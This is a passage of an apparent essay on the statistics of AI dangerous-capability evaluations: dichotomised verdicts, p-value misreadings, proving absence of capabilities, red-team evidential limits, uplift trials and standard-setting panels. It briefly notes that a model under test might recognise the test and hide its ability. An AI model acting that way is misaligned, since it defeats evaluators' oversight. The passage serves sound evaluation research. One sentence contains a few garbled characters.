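The correlation between score and verdict is their covariance divided by both standard deviations. The covariance works out to φ(z), the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. The standard deviation is 1 for the score and √(p(1 − p)) for the verdict, so the correlation is

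φ(z)/√(p(1 − p)).

The verdict is related to harm only through the score, so its correlation with harm is the score's correlation with harm multiplied by this factor. For a split at the median, φ(0) is 0.399 and the square root is 0.5, so the factor is 0.80. For a cutoff that only the top tenth of models exceed, φ(1.28) is 0.1755 and the square root is 0.3, so the factor is 0.585.

The table applies the formula to scores whose correlation with harm is 0.6. The last column gives roughly how many models a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the 5% significance level.

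| What the regulator receives | Factor | Correlation with harm | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 1 | 0.60 | 20 |
| Verdicts, cutoff at the median | 0.798 | 0.48 | 32 |
| Verdicts, cutoff at the top tenth | 0.585 | 0.35 | 62 |
| Verdicts, cutoff at the top hundredth | 0.268 | 0.16 | 300 |

Jacob Cohen's *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) compares the loss to discarding a third to two-thirds of the sample. With a median split, a study of 32 models can detect no more than a study of 20 models with full scores. With a cutoff at the top tenth, it takes 62 models to match those 20. A researcher who deleted the other 42 models would have to explain why, but replacing the scores with verdicts loses as much information and attracts less attention.

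The loss grows as the cutoff moves into the tail, where a cutoff for rare and extreme abilities is likely to be. Using more categories would recover much of this loss. Four equal bands, each scored at its average, keep 93% of the correlation.

Dichotomising does little harm if the scores fall into two well-separated groups. If half the models solve about 10% of the tasks and half about 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each group, a cutoff in the middle of the gap keeps 99% of the scores' correlation with another measure.

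Harm may also jump at a certain score instead of rising steadily. Suppose that the top-scoring tenth of models can complete a break-in and all do equal harm, while the rest do none. A cutoff at the top tenth then predicts harm perfectly, whereas the linear correlation between score and harm is only 0.585. But a cutoff at the median would correlate with harm at 0.33, worse than the raw score. The developer therefore has to know where the jump is, and Anthropic's repeated rewording of its thresholds suggests that this is hard.

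Turning a score into a pass or fail discards no information needed for the decision the verdict was designed for, if the decision-maker has only two options and the cutoff reflects the consequences of each.

### Hearing only "pass"

Someone who learns the verdict but not the score will misjudge how likely most models are to be dangerous. In the simplified hacking test from the discussion of error costs, dangerous models solve 60% of tasks on average, harmless ones solve 40%, and one model in ten is dangerous. With 50 tasks and a cutoff of 25, the probability of danger after the test depends on whether the reader learns the score or only the verdict.

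| What the reader learns | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| It passed | 0.7% |
| It solved 15 tasks (a pass) | 0.003% |
| It solved 24 tasks (a pass) | 4.7% |
| It solved 25 tasks (a fail) | 10% |
| It failed | 52% |

The chance that a model is dangerous, given only that it passed, is an average over all passing scores, most of which are well below 24. That average is far too high for the model that solved 15 tasks and too low for the one that solved 24. If a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a customer should refuse any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A customer who knew the score would therefore refuse the model that solved 24 tasks, while one who knew only that it had passed would accept it.

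The model that solved 25 tasks is about twice as likely to be dangerous as the model that solved 24 (10% versus 4.7%). Readers who know only the verdicts would think it was about 70 times as likely.

### Results on opposite sides of a cutoff

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described a related mistake in their 2006 article *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In their example, one study estimates an effect at 25 and another at 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.012), and the second is one standard error away (p = 0.32). A reader might conclude that the treatment worked in one study and not in the other.

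Comparing the studies properly means looking at the difference between them, which is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The difference is barely more than one standard error (p = 0.29), so the two studies are quite compatible.

If one AI model solves 27 of 50 hacking tasks and another solves 22, the first fails and the second passes under a limit between those scores. The gap between them is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is also about 10 points. A newspaper could accurately report that one company's model is over the limit and its rival's is not, and readers would wrongly take this as good evidence that the rival's model is less capable.

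Two tests of the same thing often disagree. Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, consider two studies of a real effect, each with an 80% chance of detecting it. In about a third of cases, one study is significant and the other is not (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Similarly, a model with a true success rate of 55% has about an 80% chance of failing the 50-task test. If two laboratories each wrote 50 new tasks and tested the model on them, they would reach opposite verdicts about a third of the time, and an observer might suspect that one had made a mistake.

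Results close to the cutoff are the least stable. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* notes that when a study finds a p-value of around 0.05, an identical study has only a 50% chance of being significant. This is because, if the first estimate is exactly right, the second is as likely to be below it as above it. The chance is lower where journals prefer significant results, because published estimates then tend to be too high.

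### How experts read a p-value

A reader who sees both the score and the verdict could simply ignore the verdict. Experiments on p-values suggest that experts find this difficult.

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, surveyed the editorial board of *Psychological Science* and researchers who had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *American Economic Review* and other leading journals. One question described two groups of patients, who had lived an average of 8.2 months (group A) and 7.5 months (group B) after diagnosis. Participants chose the most accurate summary from options that began "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". The correct answer was that group A had lived longer on average.

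The question also gave a p-value, which was irrelevant to describing what had happened to these patients. Some participants saw a value below 0.05 and others saw 0.27. Researchers who saw 0.27 were likely to answer incorrectly, although 8.2 is larger than 7.5 in both versions.

A second experiment asked for a prediction about future patients and for a choice based on the data. The same error appeared in the predictions and, to a lesser degree, in the choices, according to passages quoted in *A weapon of math destruction* (2017), a post on a linguistics blog. Undergraduates with no statistical training were less likely than the researchers to make these errors.

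One explanation was that the researchers knew too little statistics. McShane and Gal (2017) therefore tested statisticians in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, and found that they too tended to judge evidence by whether the p-value crossed 0.05. In *Science doesn't need to be so complicated*, Cabreros points out that all the statisticians tested had published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, where the study appeared. Cabreros, an applied mathematician, admits to getting the questions wrong as well.

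In one question, participants had to say which drug they would take to maximise their own chance of recovery, given that 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. In one version the p-value was 0.025, which corresponds to about 390 patients per group. With 140 patients per group, the same difference gives a p-value of 0.18. If nothing was known about the drugs beforehand, the probability that A is better is about 99% in the larger study and 91% in the smaller one. The smaller study is weaker evidence, but a patient should still choose drug A.

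McShane and Gal considered the objection that these were trick questions. Whether 8.2 is greater than 7.5 seems too easy a question for experts, so the experts might have assumed they were really being asked about significance. McShane and Gal replied that it is just as easy to see that 0.27 is not significant. They accepted that including a p-value drew attention to significance, but regarded this as their finding: trained researchers who see a p-value apply the significance test even when nobody has asked for it.

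The drug question is easier to dispute. In the comments on *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, a blog post that announced the 2017 paper, one reader argued that no sensible patient would choose without knowing the side effects and prices. Another replied that the question asked only about the chance of recovery, and the first reader conceded the point. A stronger defence of the experts is that, under Neyman and Pearson's method, researchers are supposed to compare a p-value with a fixed limit and act on the result. That could excuse a statistician who declines to choose between the drugs, but it can't justify the wrong answer about the 8.2 and 7.5 months.

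The journal published four replies to the 2017 paper. The one by Eric Laber and Kerby Shedden seems to have been the most favourable to p-values, since their fellow discussant William Briggs calls them "pro wee p" in *JASA: The Substitute for P-Values*. Briggs also quotes McShane and Gal's rejoinder, which stressed that data are typically weak because measurements of individuals contain a lot of error, samples are not especially large, and effects are small and variable. With data like that, chance can easily decide which side of 0.05 a study falls on. Gal is also one of the colleagues with whom McShane proposed abandoning statistical significance.

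In another reply, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin argued that changing the statistic would not solve the problem, because people want more certainty than their data can provide. A commenter on the blog post recalled that when some medical journals began to require confidence intervals, authors used them as significance tests. This is a problem for proposals that evaluators report graded evidence, since readers may simply check which side of the cutoff the interval is on.

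### A later experiment with students

Rao, Bye and Varma (2024) tested the same tendency with a different task in *The psychological reality of the learned “p < .05” boundary*. They showed people pairs of p-values and asked them to judge quickly whether the two were "similar" or "different". Some pairs straddled 0.05, such as 0.043 and 0.057. Others were equally far apart but on the same side of 0.05, such as 0.063 and 0.077.

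The 37 psychology graduate students in the analysis were 1.8 times as likely to answer "different" when a pair of p-values straddled 0.05 (95% interval 1.3 to 2.5). For 39 undergraduates without statistical training, the ratio was 1.07 (0.99 to 1.16). Many of the graduate students had guessed the purpose of the task, but the ratio was still 1.5 among the 18 who had not.

In a second task, participants saw three p-values, such as 0.043, 0.049 and 0.054, and judged which of the outer two was more like the middle one. The closer number is 0.054, but it is on the other side of 0.05. Graduate students were 1.14 times as likely to choose the more distant number when the three values straddled 0.05 as when they straddled another round figure. Their ratio was significant, and the undergraduates' ratio of 1.01 was not. But when Rao and colleagues compared the groups directly, the gradu的 students'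 ratio was 1.13 times the undergraduates', with an interval from 0.97 to 1.31. That interval includes 1, so the difference between the groups was not itself significant, which is the pattern Gelman and Stern described. The second task therefore adds less support for a difference between the groups than the two separate results suggest.

All the students came from one American university, and people who choose graduate study in psychology may already read numbers differently. Rao and colleagues detected no link between the boundary effect and the students' tolerance of dubious research practices, such as stopping data collection once a result looks good, though they had expected one. An exaggerated first impression may therefore do less damage to research than they had feared. However, nearly all the students disapproved of these practices, which would have made a link hard to detect.

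AI evaluators may be less prone to this error, because they have not spent years learning a single universal cutoff. Anthropic, for example, did not treat Claude Opus 4.5's score as decisive when it fell just above a cutoff. But its staff knew how the test worked and how close the score was to the cutoff, while a customer or legislator who reads that a model is "below the threshold" may not know either.

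### A risk score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

Lee and colleagues' January 2026 paper on safety cases gives an example of a verdict based on a cutoff. An organisation has set a limit of 0.25 on the risk score of a new AI system for analysing processes. Testing and field data give an estimate of 0.18, and the organisation considers the system acceptable because this is below the limit.

The example doesn't say what the score measures or how much data it came from. Suppose that it is the share of test cases in which the system makes a harmful mistake. The Wilson interval then depends on the number of cases:

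| Harmful mistakes | Estimate | 95% interval | Is the limit of 0.25 inside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 50 cases | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.31 | yes |
| 18 in 100 cases | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.27 | yes |
| 36 in 200 cases | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.24 | no |

With 50 cases, the organisation could say only that the system is probably under the limit. A system with a true error rate exactly at the limit of 0.25 would make nine or fewer mistakes 16% of the time. To keep the chance of passing such a system below 5%, the organisation would have to allow no more than seven mistakes, and the tested system, which made nine, would fail. The organisation would need about 150 cases for an estimate of 0.18 to put the whole confidence interval below the limit.

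Lee and colleagues ask for this kind of check elsewhere. One of their templates compares a measured risk with its limit "within statistical confidence interval", and they list clear intervals among the advantages of statistical reasoning. The short example omits that step, so a developer who copied it would omit it too.

Lee and colleagues' longer case study concerns a system that helps officials assess bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, reviews by a person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. The limit was 5%. If each bid counted only as consistent or inconsistent, the interval around 2.8% would run from 1.3% to 6.1%, which includes the limit. The measure must have been finer than that, because 2.8% of 200 is not a whole number, and they report that their own interval estimates stayed within the limit.

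They also describe the new process as slightly better than the old one. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 1.7 points if the data were simple counts from separate samples. Both pairs of reviewers assessed the same bids, which could make the comparison more precise, but the result is better evidence that the two processes are similar than that the new one is an improvement.

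Uncertainty is even easier to lose when one verdict becomes a premise for another. In another example from Lee and colleagues, a system counts as "acceptable and safe" because each of its four layers of protection (policy, testing, controls and monitoring) has met its criteria. The testing layer passed with a success rate above 95%, but only the pass enters the final argument. If each of the four verdicts had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four were right would be only 66%.

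## When passing a test is evidence that a danger is absent

Developers run dangerous-capability tests mainly to support the conclusion that a model can't do something, which is harder to establish than that it can. A model that breaks into a test network once has the ability, but one that fails may have had bad luck or poor tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A developer can also get an upper bound by running many attempts, if real attacks would resemble the ones in the test.

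### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The developer can rule out any p that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

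| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that failed all ten attempts at the simulated corporate network described earlier might still succeed a quarter of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 failed attempts. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how easily an attacker can retry. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

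### A claim of absence as a hypothesis test

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats a claim of absence as a one-sided test. The hypothesis tested is that the model's success rate is at or above some limit, and the developer may claim absence only if the results reject it. Like Neyman's tests for safety questions, this controls the rate of false passes first.

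The power of the test is the probability that a model whose true rate is below the limit will pass. With a limit of 1% and 299 attempts, a model passes only if no attempt succeeds. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing, but one with a rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance. To give the second model about an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need roughly 1,950 attempts and a rule that allows up to 12 successes.

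A test can also be too short to show that a danger is absent. A model with a 1% success rate fails 100 times in a row 37% of the time, so 100 straight failures can't rule out a 1% success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered. They judged each evaluation by the limit that its accompanying policy claims implied, which is open to some dispute because few companies publish a success rate that they would regard as dangerous.

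#### Stopping early

A developer can run fewer attempts by checking the results as they come in. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. They calculate that this test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent.

Suppose a dangerous model succeeds on 1% of attempts and a safe one on 0.1%, and the developer wants to limit each kind of error to 5%. A fixed-length test needs 628 attempts and clears models with two successes or fewer. In a sequential test, the developer updates the likelihood ratio of "dangerous" to "safe" after every attempt. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. The developer clears the model if the ratio falls to 1/20 and treats it as dangerous if the ratio reaches 20. A model that never succeeds is cleared after 332 attempts,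 and a single success along the way adds another 255. A safe model needs about 420 attempts on average, a third fewer than in the fixed-length test.

Wald's test requires the developer to set the stopping rule in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes newer methods that remain valid whenever the tester decides to stop. They work like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. If the hypothesis is true, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 5%. Once the stake has grown that much, the tester can stop and reject the hypothesis.

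*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a method that also lets auditors choose each test case based on earlier results. The method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. With passive sampling, 20 observations are too few to rule out rare failures, because 20 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

A developer may also worry about kinds of failure it hasn't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for ending the tests once the combined probability of all failures not yet seen is below a chosen limit. The guarantee covers inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs.

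#### Testing many capabilities

A developer who tests ten abilities, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, has a 40% chance of at least one false pass if all ten are exactly at the limit and the tests are independent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5% for each. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 failed attempts in a row per ability instead of 299. The Simes correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the second smallest with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

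Whether a correction is needed depends on how the developer uses the results. If the developer releases the model only when it passes all ten tests, no correction is needed, because a model with even one of the abilities would still have to falsely pass the test for that ability. The correction matters if the developer drops a safeguard for each test the model passes, since a single false pass then removes a safeguard that the model needs.

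### The evidential ceiling

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur uses likelihood ratios to define an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is unsafe, given how many prompts the tester can run. With a fixed set of prompts, no result favours safety more than a clean run, so the likelihood ratio of a clean run is the ceiling on evidence of safety.

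If an unsafe model gives harmful answers at a rate p and an acceptable model does so at half that rate, the ratio after n clean prompts is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If p is 1%, the ratio is 0.073, and someone who started with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe would lower it to 7%. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

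| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Chance that it gives 520 clean answers | Factor by which a clean run lowers the odds that a model is unsafe | Prompts needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

If harm is ten times rarer, a test needs about ten times as many prompts. Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. If the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even a clean run of that length can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe, so a developer worried about rarer harm needs other evidence. Such rates can still matter for a popular product. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 requests would give about 100 a day if it handled ten million requests a day.

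These figures depend on comparing the model with one that is half as harmful. If "acceptable" meant never harmful, the ratio for 520 prompts at 0.1% would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, and the boundary would move to about 1 in 144,000, but the general pattern would stay the same.

Kaur also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, and puts it at 1.4 times as strong when p is 1%. At that rate, however, both results are evidence that the model is acceptable. In 520 prompts, the unsafe model would give 5.2 harmful answers on average and the acceptable one 2.6, so a single harmful answer is fewer than expected from either and more likely to come from the acceptable model. When p is 0.1%, a single harmful answer is evidence that the model is unsafe, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run.

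#### Better attacks instead of more prompts

The same formula applies to testers who actively search for a way to provoke harm. Their failure is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable if they succeed much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. If the team fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, which lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much if the unsafe rate were 0.1%. But if the team succeeded against acceptable models 85% of the time, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

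Testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, to learn the first of these rates. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The control can mislead if the model under test recognises the test and hides its ability. Each campaign also counts as a single trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, because the prompts are not independent when each is based on the answer to the last.

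### Independent trials and representative prompts

Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. A test with no failures would then rule out failure rates above roughly 2%, instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this adjustment as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

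A similar problem arises when a test samples several answers to each prompt but counts only the prompts that failed. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that it sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and that 4 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, about half the answers were bad. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful answers, which is the rate that matters to users.

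The betting method in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* doesn't require independence, but it tests a slightly different hypothesis. For a model's attempts, the hypothesis would be that every attempt's chance of success, given the results so far, is at or above the limit. Suppose a template works against 1% of models and the tester tries 400 versions of it on one model. After the first few refusals, the later versions have almost no chance of success. The method would correctly reject the hypothesis for those versions, but the tester would have learned little about other attacks.

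Unrepresentative prompts are a more serious problem, because adding more of them doesn't help. A model may refuse every request in English and comply with the same requests in another language. If all the test prompts are in English, passing any number of them puts no upper bound on the harm rate in the other language. To extend the result to real use, the developer has to assume that the test prompts are like the ones users will send.

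Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 questions from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. This shows only that the tests differ from ordinary use, which their designers never meant them to resemble. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them. Attackers choose the prompts that work, so the average harm rate over any set of prompts can understate what a determined attacker could get from the model.

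### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some claims that a danger is absent rest on experiments with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such experiment in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff gave no technical instruction and didn't know which group a sample came from when they judged it.

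The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the difference was −1.4 percentage points (interval −9.9 to 6.9). AI help might therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

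The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Less strict measures of success suggested that AI might help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability if the model and its starting assumptions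 are right. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group had reached each step. The AI group was ahead on 21. Depending on the task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. Comparing only who finished, like any dichotomised measure, hides this progress. But they chose the combined model after seeing how few people had finished, and someone who gets further through a protocol may still fail to produce a virus.

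### "No significant difference" and "no uplift"

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work. Whether the trial supports this depends on what counts as substantial. The interval for the main outcome includes a factor of 2, which was Anthropic's warning level in its own uplift trials. The p-value of 0.759 doesn't rule out a substantial effect either, because it comes from a test of whether AI helped at all, and such a test can easily miss a real effect if few participants succeed.

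An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher states the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for any uplift study without a significant result. It uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above an upper margin and one to rule out effects below a lower margin. The study passes at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval is between the margins.

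A safety evaluator needs only the first of these tests, because AI making attackers less successful does no harm. Drug researchers use a similar one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. In an uplift study, the evaluator would use a one-sided test to show that people with AI are not much more capable than people without it.

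Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit and set no margin for ruling one out. If they had chosen a factor of 2, a one-sided test of their main result would give a p-value of about 0.07, so they could not have excluded a doubling at the 5% level. With a factor of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, the trial would have passed easily. But under that margin, a fourfold increase in successful attacks would also count as acceptable. The margin is itself a cutoff, and choosing it after seeing the interval would invalidate the test.

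Ruling out smaller effects takes much larger studies. If 6.6% of novices succeeded with or without AI, a trial would need roughly 500 people per group for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. That is more than six times the size of the 2025 trial. Ruling out a fivefold increase would take fewer than 100 people per group.

The ratio is also unstable when unaided success is very rare. If nobody in the internet group succeeds and one person with AI does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people a completely new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. But one success could equally be luck, so the evaluator should look at the counts as well as the ratio.

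#### When the evaluator must prove danger

Amazon put the burden of proof on those who would call an unreleased model dangerous. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had help from the model and others had only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

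The study counted a difference as "material uplift" only if it was significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and covered at least 10% of the grading scale. The difference also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to improve a plan they had written without it. Only the radiological plans met the standard, and Amazon added safeguards in that area before wider release.

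For the other three kinds of weapon, Gupta and colleagues reported no material uplift, which means the evidence did not meet all the conditions. Each added condition makes that outcome more likely even if the model does help. If a real effect has an 80% chance of reaching significance in each of two independent comparisons, it has only a 64% chance of doing so in both. The Bonferroni correction also made a pass easier to get, because Amazon's study started from the hypothesis of no difference and the correction requires stronger evidence to reject it. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks in this way and ask researchers to publish the uncorrected p-values too. The correction has the opposite effect for Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who start from the hypothesis that the ability is present, so a stricter test makes it harder to declare a model safe.

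*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot study, argues that such research can't rely on traditional statistical significance. It recommends combining the numbers with observations of what participants did and where they failed.

### How late a warning can come

Observations of that kind have since changed the interpretation of the 2025 trial. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Of the other 29,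 whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded.

Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, although the 29 may also have been more able than the others. The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial's result is weak evidence about the newer models.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how long a crossed threshold can go unnoticed. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and estimate a model's level as the highest that any test has detected. They assume that tests can miss an ability but never report one that the model lacks. The sensitivity r(u) describes how well the tests cover each level u. If the threshold is at y* and the model's true level is y, the probability that the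 tests have detected the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

The integral is zero when the model has just reached the threshold, so the tests detect nothing at that point. Suppose one unit on the scale is the usual gain between two releases and the sensitivity is 1 everywhere. The probability of detection is then 63% for a model one release beyond the threshold and 86% for a model two releases beyond. If the sensitivity is only 0.5, those figures fall to 39% and 63%, and the average delay before detection doubles from one release to two. If no test covers the first unit above the threshold, the probability stays at zero until the model is more than one unit beyond the threshold.

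In their simulations, Bova and colleagues trace such delays to uncertainty about how abilities will develop and to competition between laboratories, which can leave testing short of resources. They recommend dividing effort between tests just above the current estimate of what models can do and tests for much more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how far a model can go beyond the threshold undetected. The sizes of the simulated delays are illustrative, because evaluators would struggle to measure how sensitive their tests are.

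## Whether expert panels can set a defensible passing score

Even with a perfectly sensitive test, a developer still has to decide how much ability is too much. Examination boards have a similar problem, because a medical student's marks don't show where competence begins. They usually ask a panel of experts to choose the passing score by a formal procedure. A primer on cutoffs from ETS, an American testing organisation, lists the steps. The board describes in words what candidates at each level can do, sets a provisional cutoff, decides on the final one, documents the process and evaluates the results. AI developers have published such descriptions but little about the later steps.

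### The Angoff method

The best-known procedure is William Angoff's, and the version now in use comes from a footnote to a 1971 textbook chapter he wrote. The judges first agree on what a borderline candidate is like, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates, for every item on the test, the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. To do this, judges can picture a hundred borderline candidates and guess how many would get the item right. The organisers add up each judge's estimates and average the sums to get the cutoff.

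In an invented example, three judges assess a test with five items.

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The cutoff is 3.1, so a candidate needs four correct answers. Judge A alone would have required only three.

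In a review of the method, Ricker uses the standard deviation of the judges' sums as the standard error of the cutoff. That is 0.3 here, but it measures how far a single judge's sum tends to be from the average. The average of three judges' sums varies less, with a standard error of 0.3/√3, or about 0.17. Even so, if the average over all possible judges were exactly 3.1, another panel of three would have a 28% chance of averaging 3.0 or less, and candidates would then need only three correct answers. Three judges are also too few to estimate reliably how much judges differ in general. A 95% interval that allows for this runs from 2.4 to 3.8.

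On so short a test, chance affects a candidate's score more than it affects the panel's cutoff. A borderline candidate's score would have a standard deviation of about 1, six times the standard error of the cutoff. But if the same judges were just as strict or lenient throughout a 200-item test, the standard error of the cutoff would grow fortyfold, to 6.9 items, while the standard deviation of the candidate's score would grow only to 6.4. Adding items makes the score more precise relative to the length of the test, but it doesn't settle the judges' disagreement about how much candidates should know. Adding judges does reduce the standard error of the cutoff, and a panel of twelve would halve it.

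Many boards add a second round, in which the judges see one another's estimates and can revise their own. The judges usually agree more closely afterwards, but their estimates are no longer independent, so the formula makes the cutoff look more certain than it is. Convening a second, separate panel is a better check.

The judges may also be bad at the task. In *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998), James Impara and Barbara Plake asked 26 teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on each item of a science test. Even though they knew the pupils, the teachers were not very accurate for the pupils as a whole, and they were worse for the borderline pupils, on whom an Angoff cutoff depends.

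### Bookmark, contrasting groups and Hofstee

Judges using the Bookmark method don't have to estimate probabilities. The organisers use past results to arrange the items in a booklet from easiest to hardest, and each judge marks the last item that a borderline candidate would probably get right. "Probably" is usually defined as a two-thirds chance. The cutoff is the level of ability at which a candidate has that chance of getting the marked item right.

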